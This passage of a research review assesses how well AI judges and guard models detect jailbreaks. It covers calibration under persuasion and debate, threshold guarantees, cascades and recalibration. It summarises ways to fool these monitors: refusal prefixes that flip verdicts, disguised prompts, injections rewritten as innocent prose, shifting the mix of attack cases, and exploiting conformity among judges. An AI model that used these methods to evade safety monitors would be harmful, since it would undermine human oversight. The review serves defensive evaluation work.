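Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 replies, each labelled by three people. About 270 were harmful. Three small open models, prompted to act as judges, found 16, 47 and 175 of these, a recall of 0.06 to 0.65. The fourth judge, the HarmBench classifier, found 97%, but it also raised more false alarms. Gao didn't tune the prompted judges' instructions, which may explain some of their misses.

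Adding a refusal sentence before the harmful text made the prompted judges reverse between 39% and 88% of the verdicts they had got right, while the classifier reversed 0.4%. The 88% figure comes from only 16 replies. In a check of 80 replies with reversed verdicts, the opening refusal also misled one of the two human annotators twice.

Gao's study compares verdicts with human labels and doesn't test confidence, despite the word "calibration" in its subtitle. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of replies could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. That result also comes from comparing verdicts with human labels, not from testing confidence. Deliberate attacks on judges can do more damage, and some made a judge label every harmful reply as safe.

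The guard-model studies give more useful evidence that surface cues affect confidence. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of Llama Guard a user's prompt followed by a blank reply and asked about the reply. A blank reply can't be harmful, but the average probability the models gave it of being safe fell from about 63% after a harmless prompt to between 16% (Llama Guard 3) and 29% after a harmful one. The prompt affected the scores even though the question was about the reply. A disguised attack with an innocent-looking prompt might therefore make a harmful reply seem safe.

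Lek and colleagues tracked guard models' confidence by revealing XSTest prompts a tenth at a time and recording the probability of harm at each step. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard often jumped from a low probability to near certainty when a suggestive fragment appeared. In one example the fragment was "credit card details", and moving it within the sentence could reverse the verdict. LLaDA-Guard's probability changed more gradually.

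Lek and colleagues separately tested accuracy by placing one harmful cue at different points in harmless filler. Several guard models did much worse when the cue came early in a long text. This matters for long conversations, where the message that reveals harm may be one of the first.

### Persuasion and debate

A model in conversation can respond to pressure by changing its answer, and its confidence may not reflect the damage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three small open models factual questions from three collections, then sent a message urging each model to reconsider. They calculated ECE separately for the answers before and after that message. These are averages over the three collections:

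| Model | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after | Word probabilities, before | Word probabilities, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2% | 41.6% | 12.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.6% | 46.5% | 23.4% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.8% | 32.7% | 15.9% | 20.9% |

Calibration based on word probabilities got worse for every model on every collection, and calibration based on stated confidence got worse in eight of the nine cases. Llama switched from right answers to wrong ones far more often than from wrong to right. In 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. An operator who took rising confidence as a good sign would have been misled in those cases.

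Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on each model's activations. After the persuasive message, the probes' ECE was between 2% and 9%, so the activations contained enough information for a reasonable overall level of confidence.

Confidence can also rise as a debate goes on. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy questions between pairs drawn from ten models. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After every speech, each model privately stated its chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% after the openings to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches.

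This design measures overconfidence without anyone deciding who won. Every debate has one winner and one loser, so if the debaters were calibrated, their estimates of their own chances of winning would average 50%. Their average estimate was about 23 points too high at the start and 33 points too high at the end.

In 61.7% of these debates, both debaters ended by putting their own chance of winning at 75% or more. Neither had seen the other's latest speech when it gave its estimate, so both could reasonably have thought they were ahead, and Prasad and Nguyen go too far in calling this logically impossible. The debaters' average estimate was also too high, which is harder to excuse.

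Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves. Average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Telling the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50% greatly reduced their overconfidence, but average confidence still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

Debaters have a position to defend, and Zhang and colleagues' models had their own answers to defend or abandon. An AI judge usually reads a finished transcript that contains no earlier answer from the judge. These results apply more directly to a judge that monitors a live conversation, gives a verdict after every message and can see its previous verdicts, but none of these studies tested such a judge.

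### Judges over successive turns

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used AI judges to follow attacks over several turns. An attacking model tried to get harmful help from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. The same three models then scored each of about 112 replies from 1 (firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

Most of the three judges' disagreements were between a 1 and a 2, over whether a refusal was firm or soft. Both scores mean that the attack failed. All three judges gave a 4 or a 5 to the four replies that counted as successful attacks, so we can learn little from their disagreements about whether they could recognize harm. Owiredu-Ashley argues that taking the middle score prevented errors by individual judges, but the study had no human labels to show which judge was wrong, and the judges didn't report their confidence.

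*ADVERSA* also cannot show what a long conversation does to a judge, because each judge saw only the attacker's objective and the latest reply. The length of the conversation could affect a score only by changing what the chatbot wrote. Three of the four successful attacks came in the first round, so the study also provides little evidence about attacks that build up slowly.

### Many turns or an adversary?

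A multi-turn jailbreak is both long and meant to mislead. Either property could make a judge's confidence less reliable, and most of the experiments don't separate their effects.

| Study | Several turns? | Adversary? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | No | Yes | Plain and attacked prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Before and after persuasion |
| Prasad and Nguyen | Yes | Yes | Successive rounds of debate |
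| ObjexMT | Yes | Yes | Three collections of attacks |

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison has no neutral second message, such as a request to explain the answer, so some of the increase in ECE might have occurred after any second message. Prasad and Nguyen didn't test debaters without an opponent, so the debaters' confidence might have risen simply because they had written more in support of their own side. Liu and colleagues come closest to isolating the adversary's effect, since all their prompts were single messages, but they didn't use the same requests with and without an attack.

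Two studies examine conversations without an adversary. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked three models a question and then four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. Between the first and fifth turns, average confidence fell by 0.032 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 0.001 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.007 for GPT-5.2. Each average covers only 15 questions.

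The calibration figures in the same study aren't trustworthy. As a control, Harshavardhan asked the same questions repeatedly in fresh sessions, where the model had no access to its earlier answers. Gemini's ECE fell from 32.7% on the first attempt to 0.5% on the second. The model and task hadn't changed, so the scoring probably caused the drop. The small changes in confidence are therefore the study's only usable result.

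*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) separates the number of turns from the amount of information, because a model ought to become more confident as a conversation reveals more. The study compared dialogues that revealed useful information gradually with summaries that gave it in a single message. Accuracy was similar, but the confidence signals behaved very differently. The form of a conversation can therefore affect confidence even when nobody is trying to mislead the model.

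The small changes in Harshavardhan's study suggest that persuasion, rather than the extra turn, caused most of the damage in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. But the two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is weak. A better experiment would use matched harmful and harmless goals, presenting each in one message and again over several, with the same information both times. A judge would give a verdict and a confidence for all four versions. If confidence failed to track accuracy only for harmful goals spread over several messages, the cause would be the combination of a harmful goal and multiple messages. None of these studies included all four conditions.

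## Acting on a judge's confidence

An operator who can't check every verdict can accept the confident ones and pass the rest to a person or a stronger judge. The argument for selective judging goes like this:

1. A judge's verdicts are right more often when its confidence is higher.
2. With enough labelled cases, the operator can find a threshold above which few enough verdicts are wrong.
3. New cases resemble the labelled ones.
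4. The verdicts accepted on new cases will therefore have a known, acceptable error rate.

If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the operator mostly loses time. Raising the threshold doesn't lower the error rate, so unless the judge is accurate enough to trust on every case, no threshold passes a careful test and people have to review everything. A badly chosen threshold or an unfamiliar kind of case does more harm, because the operator accepts more wrong verdicts than they expect.

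Most judges' confidence ranks their verdicts better than chance, although on ObjexMT it may partly be separating easy datasets from hard ones. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that higher confidence no longer reliably goes with higher agreement when the judge's probability is spread over many alternatives. The same problem may arise when a judge states a goal in free text, because the number of possible answers isn't fixed.

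### One threshold, two judges

Suppose an operator has 1,000 jailbreak transcripts, accepts every goal the judge states with a confidence of at least 0.90, and has staff reread the rest. Suppose half the verdicts pass. If the confidence scores were accurate, at most 50 of those 500 verdicts would be wrong. On ObjexMT, about 15% of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts above this threshold were wrong, as were about 48% of Qwen3-235B's. The table uses these error rates and each judge's overall accuracy on the benchmark, and assumes that staff catch every error in the verdicts they check.

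| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts accepted | 500 | 500 |
| Errors among them, all missed | 75 | 240 |
| Human reviews | 500 | 500 |
| Errors the reviews find | 322 | 286 |
| Errors that 500 random reviews would find | about 199 | 263 |

At six minutes per transcript, the reviews take 50 hours with either judge. They find 123 more errors than reviewing a random selection would with Claude as the judge, but only 23 more with Qwen3, so Qwen3's confidence is hardly worth using.

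A higher threshold lets fewer errors through but requires more reviews. If a quarter of the verdicts passed at 0.95, staff would have to read 750 transcripts. At ObjexMT's error rates for that threshold, the 250 unread verdicts would still include 16 errors if Claude were the judge, or 99 if Qwen3 were. The operator can't work out these error rates from the confidence scores alone, and needs labelled cases to choose the threshold.

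### Trust or Escalate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. Their judges compare two answers or two summaries, and a verdict counts as right if it matches the majority of human raters.

The method starts with a confidence measure called simulated annotators. The judge gets up to five examples of one person's preferences and predicts which answer that person would choose from a new pair. It repeats this with examples from up to five people. The average of the predicted probabilities gives both the verdict and the confidence, so confidence is low when the simulated people disagree.

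For GPT-4-turbo judging chatbot answers, this reduced the ECE from 0.217 with ordinary token probabilities to 0.095, and raised the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.215 and an AUROC of only 0.550. But most of the gain didn't depend on real human preferences. When Jung and colleagues replaced the preferences in the examples with random ones, the ECE was still 0.113 and the AUROC 0.705. Most of the gain seems to have come from averaging over several different prompts.

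To set the threshold, the operator collects about 500 cases with human labels and starts from a very strict value, such as 0.999. At each value, the operator counts the errors among the accepted cases and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. For example, if 5 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the 90% upper bound is about 9%. The operator keeps lowering the threshold until this upper bound reaches the target.

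The resulting guarantee has two parts:

P(verdict matches the human majority | confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ

Here α is the error rate the operator will tolerate, and δ is the chance that an unlucky set of labelled cases produces a threshold with an error rate above α. Jung and colleagues set δ to 0.1.

A cascade extends the method to several judges. Mistral-7B judges each pair first, GPT-3.5 judges the pairs on which Mistral isn't confident enough, and GPT-4-turbo judges those that remain. If GPT-4-turbo isn't confident enough either, the system gives no verdict. Each judge has its own threshold, set on the labelled cases that the earlier judges left undecided, and each gets a third of the allowance δ.

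Jung and colleagues tested the cascade on summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement. They randomly split the data 1,000 times into labelled and new cases.

| Method | Pairs judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold of 0.9 taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold set from the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
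| Cascade, thresholds set from the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

If a threshold's observed error rate only just meets the target, its error rate on new cases will exceed the target about half the time, as the third row shows. Using the upper bound on the error rate instead fixed this and reduced coverage only slightly.

On real conversations with chatbots, GPT-4 matched the human preference about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade judged 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91.0% of the splits. GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the verdicts.

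The savings depend on the number of simulated annotators. With five, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one, it cost about two-thirds as much and judged nearly as many pairs (60.9%). Neither figure includes the cost of having people judge the pairs the cascade declined, which were a third or more of the total. Those pairs are also harder for people, who agreed with each other 82% of the time on them, compared with 90% on the pairs the cascade judged.

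The guarantee applies to the average error rate across all accepted verdicts, so the rate can be much higher for some kinds of case. Suppose a judge accepts 1,000 verdicts, 20 of them on jailbreaks. If it is wrong on 10 of those 20 and on 39 of the other 980, its overall error rate is 4.9%. It meets a 5% target even though half its accepted verdicts on jailbreaks are wrong.

Later methods provide similar guarantees. *SCOPE* (2026) limits the error rate among accepted comparisons, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has an uncertain judge search the web before passing a case to a person. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) states that its guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, as if all the cases had been shuffled together and split into two groups.

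### A cheap judge backed by GPT-6

A cascade can also be designed to match a strong judge at lower cost, without leaving any cases to people. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgements, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6.

JEV judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the cascade averaged the probabilities. If the larger average was at least 0.9, the cascade used JEV's verdict. Otherwise, it used GPT-6's. The team chose this threshold on 96 labelled pairs before looking at results on 1,610 others. They later ran the cascade live on two new sets of pairs, using 100 labelled pairs to choose a stricter threshold for each (0.95 and 0.99).

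| Test | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Live: maths, code, knowledge, instructions, 400 pairs | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| Live: JudgeBench, answers by Claude, 170 pairs | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

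On the harder JudgeBench pairs, the cascade kept 99% of GPT-6's accuracy. On RewardBench it beat GPT-6, because JEV was right about some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong. The weaker JEV was, the more pairs the cascade sent to GPT-6, so it saved less money but kept its accuracy.

JEV's confidence was a weaker signal on some kinds of text. When the wrong answer was written more elaborately, the AUROC of JEV's confidence fell to 0.76, from 0.84 for pairs written in the same style. The cascade would still have kept 98.9% of GPT-6's accuracy on those more difficult pairs. JEV also judged whether 200 free-form replies contained false statements, without a reference text to check them against. It agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time, but its average confidence was 0.91. Its AUROC was 0.498, the same as guessing, so no confidence threshold could have helped. The two other judges tested on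 those replies did about as badly and were even more confident.

The choice of labelled cases caused another failure. With GPT-5.6 as the stronger judge, the threshold chosen from the 96 pairs was 0.7, and the cascade lost 4.8 percentage points of accuracy on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the pairs came from JudgeBench, so the easier pairs had more influence on the threshold. Li and colleagues simulated many such choices of threshold. When they based the threshold on the observed loss in accuracy, the cascade lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of the simulations. Allowing for sampling error reduced this share to about 5% with 96 labels, and setting a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced it to 0.6%.

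This cascade limits how much accuracy an operator loses compared with GPT-6, but it doesn't limit the error rate. If GPT-6 misjudges disguised conversations, sending it more of them won't help. None of these tests included jailbreaks spread over several messages.

### Adjusting the confidence scores

An operator can recalibrate the confidence scores instead of moving the threshold. The two common methods are easiest to follow with confidence written as odds. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1.

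temperature scaling: new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

Platt scaling: new odds = c × (old odds)^a

The operator chooses T, or a and c, to fit labelled cases as closely as possible. With T = 2, odds of 9 become 3, so a confidence of 0.9 falls to 0.75. With a = 1/2 and c = 1/3, the same odds of 9 become 1, so the confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

Temperature scaling can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so it couldn't have calibrated the judges on ObjexMT's hardest dataset, where they were confident but usually wrong. Platt scaling could have, because its added constant, c, can lower every score.

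Neither method changes the order of the scores, as long as a is positive. An operator who sets a threshold from labelled cases therefore gains nothing by recalibrating first. Recalibration matters when people use the scores as probabilities, for instance to weigh the expected harm from an error against the effort of a review.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tests whether a recalibration fitted on one kind of task works on another. Thirteen judges stated the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, including maths, code, summaries and factual questions. The researchers fitted each recalibration method on 24 cases from one domain and tested it on 24 cases from another. They made 1,176 of these transfers, using answers from two small models. The table covers the main group of 448 transfers, which used eight small open judges.

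| Method | Fitted on | Average Brier score | Transfers that made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | – | 0.414 | – |
| Platt | One other domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature | One other domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature | All seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt | 16 cases from the new domain | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 cases from the new domain | 0.243 | 9% |

Sixteen labelled cases from the new domain were more useful than 24 from another domain. The simpler method also transferred better than Platt scaling, probably because Platt scaling fits the old domain's accuracy as well as the judge's general overconfidence. But even the best score, 0.243, is barely better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always reporting 0.5. These judges' confidence contained little information, and recalibration mostly made them less confident in all their judgements.

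Recalibration fitted on another domain did more harm to better judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with a Brier score of 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on another domain raised the score by 0.052 on average, while fitting it on 16 cases from the new domain lowered the score by the same amount. These figures come from only one judge, and each test used only 24 cases.

Afrin and Shihab also checked whether a difference in accuracy between two domains predicts a bad transfer. The correlation was weak (0.25, with an interval that included zero) and fell to 0.09 with answers from the second model. A judge can be equally accurate in two domains even if its high scores mark correct answers in one and wrong answers in the other.

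Recalibrating without updating the threshold can also make results worse. When the researchers applied Platt scaling fitted on other domains but still accepted every score of at least 0.5, the share accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average cost of errors and reviews rose from 0.507 to 0.728 per case.

Li and colleagues found a similar problem even when they fitted and tested temperatures on cases from the same benchmark. Temperatures fitted on small samples improved JEV's probabilities for new cases in one benchmark but worsened them in the other two.

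### When an attacker chooses the cases

All these guarantees hold only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild departure from this by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of the splits, although it judged fewer pairs. But the test didn't include cases chosen to fool the judge.

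An attacker can break a guarantee on a judge's error rate by using more of the attacks that already work. Suppose 5% of a judge's accepted verdicts are wrong on one kind of conversation and 50% on another. If the harder kind makes up a tenth of the accepted verdicts, the overall error rate is 9.5%, which meets a 10% target. If attackers switch to it until it makes up 60%, the error rate rises to 32%, even though the judge and its threshold haven't changed. Similarly, in ObjexMT, a change in the mix of conversations greatly changed Claude Sonnet 4's error rate at confidence levels above 0.90.

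An attacker can also invent a disguise that the labelled cases don't include. Biswas used a program with no access to the detectors' internals to rewrite prompt injections as innocent-looking prose. The detectors missed nearly all of them, with high confidence, and some of the rewritten attacks still worked on the models the detectors were meant to protect.

An operator can't reliably detect the problem from unlabelled transcripts. Suppose a judge gives every transcript in a new batch of similar-looking ones the same confidence, and its verdicts could be right either 25% or 75% of the time. Any number the operator substitutes for that confidence will be off by at least 25 percentage points under one of those two possibilities. Afrin and Shihab use this example to prove that no method can guarantee calibration on new cases without labels from them or some assumption about how they relate to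 the old ones.

### What an operator can do about it

One response is to set the threshold to limit the error rate on attacks alone, so that thousands of easy, harmless conversations can't hide missed attacks. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of limit to judges that return only "block" or "allow". These judges give no confidence score to put a threshold on, so the method chooses among different instructions for the judge. It calculates an upper bound on the share of attacks missed under each set of instructions, discards any set whose bound exceeds the limit, and keeps the remaining set that lets through the most harmless messages.

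This needs a moderate number of labelled attacks. If a judge with one fixed set of instructions catches all 45 attacks in a test, the operator can be 90% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such attacks. Choosing among 20 sets of instructions with the same confidence takes at least 104 attacks, because with more sets there is a greater chance that one does well by luck. But the guarantee of Jawad and colleagues assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The operator therefore has to keep labelling new attacks and repeating the test, and will always be somewhat behind the latest attacks.

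Another option is to escalate conversations based on their visible features, regardless of the judge's confidence. ObjexMT's judges did far worse on one set of machine-written attacks than on attacks written by people, but were nearly as confident. An operator who could recognize the harder kind could send all of it for review. But nobody labels the origin of conversations in live traffic, and attackers can imitate whichever kind gets less scrutiny.

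*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger classifier. Because a flag only triggers a second check, the small classifier can flag many harmless exchanges without blocking them. In human red-teaming, no single jailbreak got answers to all the target questions in as much detail as a model without safeguards would give. However, an attack that the small classifier rates as completely harmless would never reach the larger one.

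Adding judges helps less than one would expect because judges make many of the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which also tested JEV, the median score of three judges was less accurate than the best single judge on four of seven sets of graded texts, though the difference was significant on only one. Cascades in that study mainly saved money, matching the best language-model judge on seven sets at 6% to 47% of its cost.

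Judges on a panel should also work separately. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested models that return a set of possible answers guaranteed to include the right one 90% of the time. When the models saw other models all give the same wrong answer, the rate fell to 74% on the same questions. An attacker who controlled one channel between the judges could exploit this.

Red-teamers can also tell the judge the objective, so that it only has to decide whether the chatbot's reply helps with that objective. Kim and colleagues recommend this but didn't test it. The judges in *ADVERSA* received the objective, but that study can't show whether this made them more reliable.

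An operator monitoring its own users can instead list the harms it most wants to prevent and ask the judge about each one. "Does this conversation help someone do X?" has a yes-or-no answer, so the operator can set a threshold for each harm. The judge may still miss a harmful goal that isn't on the list, or one that is listed but disguised in the conversation. Researchers could measure how much this helps by giving a judge the same conversations with and without the objective, using human labels to identify its errors, and comparing those errors and the judge's confidence in them.
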